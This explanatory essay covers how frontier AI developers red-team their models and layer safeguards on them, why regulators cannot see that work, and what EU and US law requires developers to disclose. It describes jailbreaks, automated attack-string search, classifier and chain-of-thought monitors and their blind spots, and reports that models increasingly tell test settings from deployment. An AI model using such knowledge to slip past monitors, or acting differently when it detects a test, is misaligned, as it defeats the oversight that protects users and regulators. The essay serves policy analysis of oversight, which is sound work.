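# Why regulators cannot see how frontier AI developers red-team, filter and safeguard their models

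## What red-teaming, post-processing and safety layers are

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, red-team their models before release and continue afterwards. They use what they learn in post-training, the training that follows the first large run and shapes how a model behaves, including what it refuses. They also use it to improve safety layers, which are the hidden instructions, filters, account checks and monitors placed around the model and meant to prevent harm. Post-processing is anything done to the model's output before the user receives it, such as blocking it, editing it, summarising it or replacing it with another model's answer.

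The practice is widespread, at least in published policies. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that all twelve include safeguards on deployed models. The dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

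Users see little of this work in an ordinary conversation. They get an answer, a refusal or occasionally a notice. A regulator (a public body with legal power to demand information or impose penalties, such as the European Union's AI Office) sees the same if it opens an account. To learn about the rest, it depends largely on what the developer tells it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user describes a known flaw in a web browser and asks for working code to exploit it. A security engineer might want the code to find out how urgent a patch is, but a criminal might want it too. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that September, have enough public documentation to trace how each system would handle the request. Most of the detail comes from their system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that developers publish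 with a model, so it is the companies' own account of how their systems work.

The developer first has to decide how far to trust the account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary that the company trained into the model and can switch on, without new training, for accounts it rates as higher risk. It also describes programmes that loosen restrictions for security researchers and biologists whom OpenAI has vetted. OpenAI may suspend the account or invite its holder to apply for trusted access. A user moved to the stricter boundary without being told would notice only more refusals.

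A system prompt is a block of instructions that comes before the user's words and that the user does not normally see. Whoever runs the product writes it, so Anthropic writes the prompt for its claude.ai app, and a business customer writes the prompt for an app it builds on Anthropic's programming interface (API). Changing the prompt is about the quickest fix available because it only requires editing text. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the claude.ai prompt and left the fix in training for future releases. API customers who use their own prompts do not automatically get the claude.ai update.

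The exploit request would then very probably trip a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not. Anthropic's screen for cyber misuse works partly inside the main model. A probe measures the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, on all traffic. Anything suspicious goes to a second classifier, and blocking depends on both results. OpenAI's version starts with a fast classifier that sorts conversations by topic and sends the relevant ones to a slower reasoning model, which compares the response with a taxonomy of threats. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, these checks cover memory, files, search results and connected services as well as the typed message, so a user can be blocked because of text that he or she never wrote.

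The developer's safety staff write the rules for a classifier, and a substantial change takes them weeks. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company spent "several weeks" rewriting the rules, producing new training data from them and retraining the classifier. Biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. The paper doesn't mention retraining Fable 5 itself. The update reached Anthropic's apps and platform on 6 August and was due to reach the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft later, so for a while Fable 5 blocked different questions depending on where the customer had bought it.

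If no classifier stops the request, the answer depends on post-training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals), against 59% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This layer is the slowest to change because each change requires more training and another round of tests. The user sees a written refusal and may not know which layer produced it. Software connected to the API can distinguish them. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that the model's own refusals and classifier blocks arrive under the same code, but an extra field names the classifier responsible.

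Further checks run while the model is producing its answer. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI's activation classifiers can halt the text while a second check decides whether the content is harmful, after which the text resumes or ends. The user sees only a pause. OpenAI must train and tune these classifiers separately for each model. Another monitor examines Astra's chain of thought, the working notes it generates before and between its actions, for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. This monitor runs alongside the work without delaying it, and OpenAI concedes that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. It also does not cover Chat Completions, one of the company's programming interfaces.

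A safety layer can also replace a blocked answer with one from another model. In the Fable 5 app, a blocked exploit request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user sees a notice and a label on the answer. By default, the API provides no substitute answer, and the customer's software receives a block with a reason. Anthropic chooses the substitute model and can change it. For example, blocked biology questions now go to Claude Opus 5.

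At launch, one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards was designed to weaken answers to requests related to building frontier AI models without telling the user, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original passage, which listed prompt modification and steering vectors (numerical nudges to the model's activations) among the methods. After an outcry, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible, within 48 hours by thezvi's count. The episode showed that a developer can degrade answers without users seeing any sign of it, and can drop the practice in two days.

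After a conversation ends, the log remains. OpenAI may send accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer, who can restrict or ban them. Users learn of a review only if it leads to action against their account. Company policy and contracts determine how long the log is kept. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days for models of Fable 5's class. OpenAI has promised some customers that it will retain none of their data, and says it therefore cannot always explain in detail why its monitor stopped a task.

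### How a red-teaming exercise runs

A red-teaming exercise starts from a threat model, a written account of who might do what harm and which steps they would need help with. For Astra's cyber risks, OpenAI worked from scenarios such as a self-spreading exploit against widely deployed software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into financial systems with multibillion-dollar consequences. For biology, it wrote three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and a different attacker. It showed the biology scenarios to selected outsiders for comment but has not published them. The record of this stage is the scenario document and the reviewers' comments.

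Testers can be employees, domain experts, specialist firms, government institutes or automated attack programs, and the paperwork consists of contracts and terms of access. Testers with black-box access can only send requests and read answers. Privileged access includes anything an ordinary user doesn't have, such as early versions, reasoning records or internal documents. OpenAI hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks in Astra and let them see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Its own red-teamers could also read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. The four firms found no jailbreak that met the severity criteria. The in-house searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI then put mitigations in place. The two groups differed in more than access, so their results alone are weak evidence that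 access made the difference, but OpenAI says the extra information makes jailbreaks easier to find.

Someone must also choose which version of the model to test. Developers save snapshots of a model during training, and they often make a "helpful-only" variant without refusals so that testers can measure what the model can do. Anthropic's expert red-teamers in biology worked mostly with an earlier helpful-only snapshot of the model behind Fable 5. The company expected the final version to have broadly similar capabilities but did not compare the two directly. A usable record of a test names the snapshot, the system prompt and the safeguards that were switched on.

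How long a test runs can change its result, which may not be clear from a summary score. In one OpenAI assessment, Astra needed 29 hours to build its first working attack on a browser, and 12 more to adapt it to the official stable release. Astra would have failed a test with a one-day limit. The number of attempts matters in jailbreak tests too. OpenAI counts the model as successful at a budget of *n* attempts only if it withstands all *n*. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of working, the model would withstand 100 of them with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. OpenAI puts one measured part of its automated red-teaming at 200,000 hours of computing on an A100-class chip, excluding the computing used by the attacking models. The file should therefore include logs of hours, attempts and computing.

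Scoring involves choices too. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra scored 63.33%. OpenAI took the more cautious approach of counting each refusal as a correct answer, in case the model knew the answer, which raised the score to 90%. Its warning threshold was 80%, so whether the model crossed it depended entirely on how refusals were counted. Someone else could recalculate the score from the transcripts and scoring rules, but these don't show whether the model would behave the same way in real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from deployment.

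Developers then fix the problems in whichever layer is convenient and retest. OpenAI replays old jailbreaks against the new system, tries variations on them and tracks which findings it has dealt with. The useful record is a dated list that links each finding to a fix and a retest result. It goes out of date quickly. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date faster than assurance about logging or governance, because attack methods keep changing.

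The last stage is the decision to release. At OpenAI, an internal Safeguards Report went to the Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation, and the leadership then decided that the protections were sufficient. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on the risk analysis. The paper trail is the report, the recommendation, any recorded dissent and the sign-off. OpenAI's public card includes a summary of its Safeguards Report.

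### One model, several configurations

A company usually runs several versions of the same model. The public product has the full set of safeguards. The business interface lets customers make some choices, such as the system prompt and what happens after a block. Vetted customers may get a version with fewer restrictions, because defending a computer network or developing a vaccine can look a lot like preparing an attack. Staff use an internal version, often before release and under separate monitoring. The helpful-only version is used for testing.

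Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the version that Anthropic reserves for trusted partners, have the same weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement. On ExploitBench, a test built on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 without safeguards reached an average of 10.44 of 16 milestones towards a full exploit. With Fable 5's safeguards in place, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but on average only after 27 turns of work. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 helps no more with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does.

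The gap is just as wide at OpenAI. In its default configuration, Astra completes 2.4% of a set of tasks that call for proof-of-concept exploits. Under Daybreak Blue, the company's access programme for verified defenders, it completes 92%. So the engineer with the browser flaw and a stranger who asks the same question are in effect using different systems.

The statement "the model was tested" is therefore incomplete unless the developer names the snapshot, the system prompt, the classifiers and their date, the type of account and the interface. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that even independent evaluators of Fable 5 could not readily tell whether the new model or a lesser one was answering, and that some withheld their own test questions because of Anthropic's data-retention policy.

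### Three audiences

Whether something is hidden also depends on who is looking. The public has the product, the system card and press coverage. Testing institutes may get much more access. These are government bodies that test models by agreement with developers, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic, for example, gave the UK institute early snapshots of Mythos 5 for open-ended testing. But these institutes cannot compel anyone to give them anything. A regulator can, within the limits of its statute. It may also receive confidential papers such as the Model Report, the safety and security document that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice submit to the AI Office for each covered model. But a regulator may have that document without ever having run the model.

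Information available to one audience does not automatically reach others. People using Fable 5 could not see its silent safeguard at work, although a paragraph in the public system card disclosed it. Only a few chosen reviewers know OpenAI's biological scenarios, and the public system card does not show whether any regulator has seen them.

A company could keep internal records of most of the practices described so far. Whether the law requires it to keep those records or hand them over is a separate question.

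| Practice | Record that would show it |
|---|---|
| Account checks and trusted access | Eligibility rules; history of each account's status |
| Hidden system prompt | Dated versions of the prompt for each product |
| Classifiers | Written rules, version dates, thresholds, measured error rates |
| Refusal training | Behaviour policy used in training; refusal tests on a named snapshot |
| Replacing or weakening an answer | Routing log with the model requested, the model that answered, any hidden change and the notice shown |
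| Logging and human review | Retention settings; review queue; enforcement decisions |
| Red-team testing | Threat scenarios, terms of access, configuration, hours and attempts, transcripts, scoring rules |
| Fixes and retests | Dated list of findings, each with its fix and repeat result |
| Release decision | Internal safeguards report, recommendation, dissent, sign-off |

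## Why developers withhold information and why oversight needs it

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out three building blocks for regulating the most capable models: a process for writing safety standards, a way for regulators to see into development, and a means of enforcing the standards. The paper calls the second block regulatory visibility, and the other two depend on it. Officials who don't understand current practice may regulate the wrong thing, and they cannot penalise a breach they cannot detect. The paper lists four routes to visibility: voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily agree with every claim.

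Economists call the underlying problem information asymmetry, which means that one party has information the other needs but lacks. AI developers know which safety problems came up during development and how their models performed in internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. Outsiders can't get this information by repeating the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build. Developers also use systems internally that are more capable than the ones they sell.

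### What a regulator cannot decide without the information

A rule might require a developer to have experts attack its safeguards before release. If the developer states only that the experts did so, without giving the configuration they tested or the hours they spent, a regulator can confirm that a document exists but cannot judge whether the developer complied.

Comparing firms is even harder. OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate for Astra comes from a set of jailbreaks that OpenAI chose. If a competitor reported 95% on an easier set, a regulator who saw only the two percentages could rank the companies in the wrong order.

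To set a standard, officials need to know what testing costs and what more testing would find. Before requiring 500 hours of expert red-teaming, for example, they would want to know whether testers still find serious flaws after 400 hours. Public documents have provided little of this information. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six published exercises and found no full cost reported for any of them.

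Safeguards also change after release. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier and withdrew its silent safeguard, and it announced both changes publicly. But a company could loosen a classifier's threshold to reduce false alarms without telling anyone. A regulator relying on evidence from launch would then be assessing an outdated version of the system and would have no reason to check again.

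*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes who should receive which information from developers. Details of training runs, training data and planned uses would go only to government. Test results, incidents, near misses and descriptions of safeguards would go to government, other developers that report in return, and independent experts with the necessary security. For biological risks, all three would learn the size and skills of the red team, its methods and results, and the measures against jailbreaks. The public would receive neither category of information. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. A technique for making a model behave as intended is both a detail of development and a safeguard, so it is unclear who should see it.

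### Why silence ought to unravel

One argument in economics holds that none of this machinery should be necessary. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asks whether a seller who knows a product's quality can gain by withholding that information. His example is a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or print a vague label, but may not lie. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have printed "at least three" and charged more. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result, in which buyers assume that whatever a salesman holds back counts against the product.

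Suppose three AI developers have safeguards that rate 90, 60 and 30 on some agreed scale. Customers know the three ratings but not which developer has which, and they value each product at the rating they expect. If nobody discloses anything, customers value every product at the average, 60. The developer rated 90 gains 30 points by publishing its rating, so it publishes. Customers now know that the other two rate 60 and 30, so they value each at 45. The developer rated 60 gains 15 points by publishing, so it publishes. Customers can then work out that the last developer rates 30, even if it discloses nothing.

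Vague claims don't help a seller either. Grossman shows that if a seller discloses only a set of possible qualities, a rational buyer assumes the worst of them, since a seller with anything better would have said so. On this reasoning, a reader should take "we conducted extensive red-teaming" to mean the least testing that a developer could honestly describe that way.

Developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring, so the unravelling argument does not fully hold for AI safeguards. If it did, developers would all be equally open, and a law against false statements would make a duty to report unnecessary.

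### Where the argument breaks down

Grossman assumes that anyone can check a seller's claim after the sale at no cost, as when buyers count the apples they bought. By contrast, he says, nobody can verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because "best" has no precise meaning. A claim of "robust safeguards" can't be verified for the same reason. Even a numerical score may not settle whether safeguards are robust, since the score in Astra's laboratory test depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. If customers can't check ratings, a developer rated 30 can also claim 90. Customers then have reason to ignore all such claims, and an honest developer rated 90 gains nothing by stating its rating.

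Disclosure also costs money, and a modest cost is enough to stop the unravelling partway. If all the developers are silent at first and publishing a credible rating costs the equivalent of 20 points, the developer rated 90 still publishes, because it ends up with 70 instead of 60. The developer rated 60 stays quiet, because it would end up with 40 by publishing and 45 by staying quiet. Its silence benefits the weakest developer, which is also valued at 45, above its own rating. If publishing cost 40 points, even the best developer would end up with 50 instead of 60, so no developer would publish.

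A developer's incentive to disclose also depends on whether its customers value safeguards. Grossman's buyers care about quality and will pay for it, but the people harmed by a misused model are often not its customers. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, in which companies have too little reason to prevent harms to third parties. Some customers may even prefer weaker safeguards. A biologist whose legitimate questions Fable 5 kept blocking would have had little reason to pay extra for a stricter classifier. If customers in the three-developer example valued all three products equally whatever their ratings, a developer would lose nothing by staying silent.

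Buyers can draw conclusions from a seller's silence only if they also know that the seller has the information. If the seller might never have counted the apples, an unlabelled box doesn't reveal how many it holds. Similarly, when an AI developer reports no result for a difficult test, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the result was unfavourable or nobody ran the test.

Grossman argues that warranties can reveal qualities that are too expensive to verify. A car buyer cannot inspect the workmanship but can see a breakdown, so a maker who refuses to offer a full warranty reveals that the workmanship is poor. This works only if the chance of a breakdown depends on nothing but the quality of the product. The chance that someone uses a model in a cyberattack depends heavily on who is attacking, and investigators may struggle to trace the damage to a particular design choice. A warranty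 against misuse would therefore be hard to price and enforce.

A regulator could restore some of these conditions by defining the rating, punishing false reports, and treating a missing answer as an unfavourable one. The last measure would be fair only if the regulator knew when a developer had a good reason for not answering.

### The reasons for secrecy

#### Trade secrets

The rules and training examples behind a good classifier take work to produce, and a competitor could copy them. Bengio and colleagues accept intellectual property and competitive advantage as legitimate reasons for disclosing little about training data, but warn that withholding this information can also hide the use of unlicensed material. These commercial reasons apply less to regulators, because they don't sell models. Kolt and colleagues propose incident reports that would describe the hazardous use but omit the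 model's architecture, training methods and data. Government would receive the commercially sensitive material separately, and competitors would not receive it.

Trade secrecy is a reason to keep certain documents from the public, because competitors can read anything the public can. It is a poor reason to keep them from officials who are legally bound to confidentiality, unless those officials leak. It also doesn't justify everything that developers withhold from the public. Feffer and colleagues consider the cost of a red-teaming exercise relatively safe to publish, and it is hard to see how a competitor would use the number of hours spent on one.

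#### Help to attackers

The risk of misuse is a much better reason for secrecy, because people could use a list of jailbreaks that still work to misuse a model. One of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied concerned national security, and the developer kept the findings private because it considered them too sensitive.

A principle of cryptography that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883 goes against this. It holds that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about its design except the key. Designs leak sooner or later, and keeping them secret stops outsiders from examining them for flaws.

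The principle carries over to AI safeguards only in part. The owner of a cipher can quickly replace a stolen key, but a classifier has no separate key because its behaviour is spread through its trained weights. Someone who learns exactly what it flags can look for wording that it misses, which is consistent with OpenAI's view that inside information makes jailbreaks easier to find. But much of what developers withhold is more like a cipher's design than its key, such as whether a filter exists, how often it errs, how long testers spent on it and which risks nobody tested. An attacker could use an error rate to pick the easiest target and a list of untested risks to decide where to begin, but both are far less useful than a working jailbreak.

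Attackers may also find ways around safeguards without disclosed information. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes an automated method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for finding strings of text that break a model's refusals. The strings worked on a range of models. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that as AI drives down the cost of searching for software flaws, attackers will find a flaw whether or not anyone has disclosed it. If the same is true of safeguards, secrecy will delay attackers less and less. That is an extrapolation, though, since the paper deals with software vulnerabilities and how they are patched.

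Disclosing some attacks is clearly useful. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from an early red-teaming exercise so that others could test their own models with them. But publishing a method that still works against a live product seems hard to defend.

Sharing information with a regulator creates a risk of theft, because an agency that held every developer's unfixed jailbreaks would be an attractive target for spies and criminals. Anderljung and colleagues would reduce this risk by having the agency collect only what is clearly necessary, limit how long it keeps the information, and restrict access to a few people. A regulator could also ask for the number and severity of open findings immediately, but for the attacks themselves only after the developer has fixed the vulnerabilities. The security risk is therefore a reason to control how and when a regulator receives the information.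 It would justify withholding everything only if the agency could not keep the information secret.

#### Legal liability

A written finding that a safeguard failed is useful to anyone who later sues. Kolt and colleagues list legal exposure and damage to reputation among the obstacles to reporting. They also raise the more troubling possibility that some developers might run less rigorous safety tests if they had to disclose the results, since a company can't be made to hand over a result it never obtained.

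Confidentiality does little to ease developers' fear of liability, unlike their concern about trade secrets, because the regulator that receives the information may also be the one that imposes the fine. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours, legal provisions that protect a company from liability arising from its participation in reporting. They also suggest removing names from some reports, mainly those sent to other developers and outside experts, since a government with adequate security should know whose model failed.

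A broad safe harbour could let a company report a danger, do nothing about it and escape the consequences, leaving the people who are hurt to bear the loss. A narrower one would stop claimants from using the report as evidence but still let them sue for the harm itself. Another option is to require companies to run the tests as well as report the results, so that they cannot protect themselves by not looking for dangers. Secrecy already favours companies, because victims find it harder to trace a harm to a design choice when information about risk management is not public. Fear of liability may justify some protection for candid reports, but it cannot by itself justify withholding them from a regulator, because companies in every regulated industry want to avoid penalties.

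#### Cost and speed

Writing reports takes time from people who could be improving safeguards, and smaller developers may not have staff to spare. A developer that delays a release for more testing or documentation can lose customers to one that doesn't, and Kolt and colleagues expect companies to hesitate to report unless their competitors do too. Requiring all developers in a jurisdiction to report removes much of that disadvantage among them, but not against competitors elsewhere.

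The work involved in disclosure depends a good deal on what a regulator asks for. OpenAI had already written an internal Safeguards Report for Astra, so sending an agency a confidential copy would take little effort. A public version would take more, because someone would have to remove whatever could help an attacker or a competitor.

Speed is a stronger objection to requiring permission than to requiring notice. A developer that discovers a dangerous jailbreak on a Friday should not have to wait for an official's approval to fix it, but it could still report the change on Monday. Cost and speed justify short forms and sensible deadlines, with some help for small firms.

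#### Whether telling the regulator is enough

These replies support telling regulators much more than the public, which is roughly what Kolt and colleagues propose. The weakness of this arrangement is that private knowledge doesn't always lead to action. Feffer and colleagues recount how researchers told OpenAI of a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data. OpenAI changed the product only after the researchers published their finding 90 days later. Anthropic likewise made Fable 5's silent safeguard visible after a public outcry. Neither case proves that publicity caused the change, since OpenAI may have been working on a fix throughout the 90 days. A regulator with the power to set deadlines could also apply pressure in private. But where no such regulator exists, or where it is slow, publicity may be the main pressure on a developer.

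### Red-teaming as "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues argue against taking developers' tests on trust. They reviewed six red-teaming exercises, which covered systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and early versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They conclude that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", which reassures people without necessarily making them safer.

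Most of the paper's evidence shows how little an outsider could tell about the exercises. Companies used the word "red-teaming" for very different activities. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while some expert exercises lasted six or seven months. Testers with little time sometimes kept attacking the same weakness because it easily produced harmful answers. Specific examples of bad behaviour were published for only three of the six exercises. All six found problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. Accounts of what happened next were often too vague to show whether the developer had fixed the problems. The paper warns that red-teaming could become "approval-stamping", where a company says that it tested its model but gives no further details.

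The choice of which risks to test also matters. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that the authors consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. A developer could truthfully report many tests but have looked very little at the dangers a regulator cares about most. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also criticizes current efforts for concentrating on technical flaws in models and neglecting the wider questions that red-teaming addressed in its military and cybersecurity origins.

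In all six cases that Feffer and colleagues studied, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their sample is old by the standards of the field, and the system cards for Fable 5 and Astra contain far more detail than the documents of 2022 and 2023. Feffer and colleagues also concede that companies may be doing effective work in private. That concession is awkward for developers, because outsiders cannot distinguish a company that does such work from one that only says it does.

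Spelda and Stritecky, two security scholars at Charles University in Prague, make a more radical argument. They argue that the public and regulators accepted safety claims about language models because they saw developers routinely testing and making promises, not because the tools were powerful. In their view, no amount of testing can guarantee safety. They borrow an argument about ordinary software, where the number of possible paths through a program grows exponentially with the number of branches. A program with 50 independent yes-or-no branches has 2^50 paths, more than a thousand trillion. Testers cannot run them all, so they run a sample and infer the rest, relying on an assumption about how errors are distributed that they cannot verify. The problem is worse for language models because they accept almost any text.

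The point about guarantees seems right, but it proves less about oversight than it might appear to. Regulators approve medicines after trials that cannot rule out every side effect. They need evidence good enough for the decision, and some idea of how wrong it could be. Spelda and Stritecky cite evidence that classifiers can make jailbreaking harder, which suggests that the exercise is not just for show.

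To answer the charge of theatre, a developer would have to disclose enough for someone else to judge the test. Feffer and colleagues set a minimum of four items:

- the resources that the exercise consumed;
- whether it succeeded by goals and measures fixed beforehand;
- the mitigation steps that followed from the findings;
- any other evaluations of the same system.

They also want reports to name the significant risks that testers knowingly left unexamined, and their list of questions for red teams includes why any details are withheld or delayed. The requirement to set goals before testing matters because a developer that chooses its measure of success after seeing the results can nearly always report success. Filing a dated copy of the criteria with a regulator before testing would prevent this without revealing anything to attackers.

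Descriptions of red-teaming methods are easier to obtain than results. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's testers, sets out how they classify threats, offers eight lessons with case studies, and acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current red-teaming works. Publications like this suggest that companies can discuss the subject safely. But a regulator cannot learn from general lessons about 100 products whether a particular product passed, or what its developer did if it failed.

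### Paperwork without insight

More reporting could add documents without improving oversight. The paragraph on Fable 5's silent safeguard was deep in a long system card, so it technically disclosed the safeguard but did little to inform readers. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that releasing all the data from a red-teaming exercise could overwhelm the people it is meant to inform.

Requiring developers to report red-teaming results can also make red-teaming less effective. Feffer and colleagues cite Wood and Duggan's warning that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one may produce less information about vulnerabilities. A red team works best when it looks for failures that would embarrass its employer. If every finding goes straight to the authorities, managers have a motive to narrow the team's instructions or soften its conclusions.

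Even a complete, honest report may mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable versions, so an official who read only those scores would not have noticed the problem.

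These are good objections to collecting documents for their own sake, but weaker ones to giving a regulator access, because an official who can question staff, ask for the transcripts behind a score or order a repeat test can look beyond what the company chose to write down. Officials need expertise to use that access. Kolt and colleagues say governments will have to develop the necessary mix of security, technical skill, authority and independence, and they propose public funding for it as well as penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

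Regulators also need to limit what they request. Anderljung and colleagues advise collecting only what is clearly necessary in order to limit leaks, but doing so would also reduce paperwork. Regulators have little reason to ask a question if no answer could change a decision. A single page stating which classifier changed, when it changed and how it did in the retest would let a regulator decide whether to look at the product again.

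## What the law entitles regulators to know

A regulator can insist on being told something, even in a one-page notice that a classifier has changed, only if a law entitles it to that information. In early December 2026, the European Union had the strongest rights to such information. Its AI Act requires developers to document their red-teaming, fine-tuning and system design, and to give the documents to the AI Office on request. Most of what the Office receives without asking comes from a code of practice that developers can choose not to sign. California requires developers to publish policies and submit short confidential summaries, and New York will require much the same from January 2027. Neither the US federal government nor the United Kingdom had a frontier AI law in force that required developers to report what their red teams find.

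| Jurisdiction | What developers must provide | When | Check on its truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: sent automatically by signatories of the Code of Practice | Safety policy (the "Framework"); Model Report with test results, model versions and system prompt | Framework within five business days of its confirmation; Model Report before release | Random samples of test transcripts; outside evaluators, with exceptions |
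| EU: sent automatically by every developer of a systemic-risk model | Notice that it is developing such a model; reports of serious incidents | Notice during development; incidents "without undue delay" | The Office's powers to ask for more |
| EU: on request | Technical documentation; further information needed to judge compliance; access to the model | By the deadline in the request | Official evaluation of the model; fines |
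| US federal | No binding duty to report tests or safeguards | – | None |
| California (SB 53) | Published framework and release reports; confidential summaries of risk from internal use; critical incidents | Before release; every three months; 15 days or 24 hours for incidents | Penalties and whistleblowers, but no independent verification |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Much as in California, plus registration | From 1 January 2027; 72 hours for most incidents | No independent verification |
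| Illinois (SB 315) | Audits | From 2028 | The audits themselves |
| United Kingdom | Nothing under a frontier AI statute | – | None |

### What the EU makes developers write down

The strictest EU duties concern "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, puts the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a training run. A developer above that threshold is exempt only if the AI Office grants a waiver. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which can also designate models because of their capabilities or number of users. The duties apply to any developer that places such a model on the EU market, including developers based outside the EU.

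Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation of their training and testing process and evaluation results. They must give it to the AI Office or a national authority only "upon request", so a company can comply for years without any official reading it.

*Article 55* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds a duty for developers of systemic-risk models to conduct and document adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Their methods must reflect "the state of the art", but the article sets no minimum number of hours, attempts or testers.

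Annex XI of the Act lists what the documentation must contain. For systemic-risk models, this includes evaluation strategies and results, measures for internal or external adversarial testing, adaptations of the model such as alignment and fine-tuning, and how the system's software components feed into one another. These items cover red-teaming, most of post-training, and at least the layout of the safety layers.

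The wording is open to some dispute. The entries on adversarial testing and system architecture apply only "where applicable". A developer describing its measures for conducting a red-team exercise could explain who attacked the model and how, yet leave out the jailbreaks that still worked. It might also argue that a classifier is a separate product that doesn't belong in the model's file, although the entry on software components suggests that it does. The Office can settle such disputes by asking for additional information, if it notices that something is missing.

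### What reaches the AI Office without a request

The European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, known as systemic-risk models. The Commission's AI Office learns from the notice that the model exists, but little about how safe it is.

The fuller reports come from the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Kodama and Chen count OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and has to show by other adequate means that it complies. In its guidelines, the Commission warns such companies to expect more requests for information, because the Office will know less about how they work.

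Signatories first write a Framework, a general policy on how they test for serious risks and decide whether to release a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they must confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before launch. The Office then receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

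Suppose a new signatory notifies the Commission on 1 March and launches its model on 1 June. The Office would have the Framework by about 5 April. It might not receive any test results until the end of May, because the signatory can submit its Model Report at any time before the model goes on the market. Officials would then have little time to object, and the Code doesn't require the signatory to wait for their approval before launching.

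The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires the Model Report to describe every version of the model in use or on the market, including how their safeguards differ. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights, that comparison would be one of the most useful parts of the report. Signatories must also list the topics the model should refuse, provide the system prompt, and describe how they decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

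The report must include all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk. The developer must explain how it ran and scored each evaluation, and how it drew out the model's full abilities. It must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks from the model at full capability. These requirements address several of Feffer and colleagues' complaints about published red-teaming exercises.

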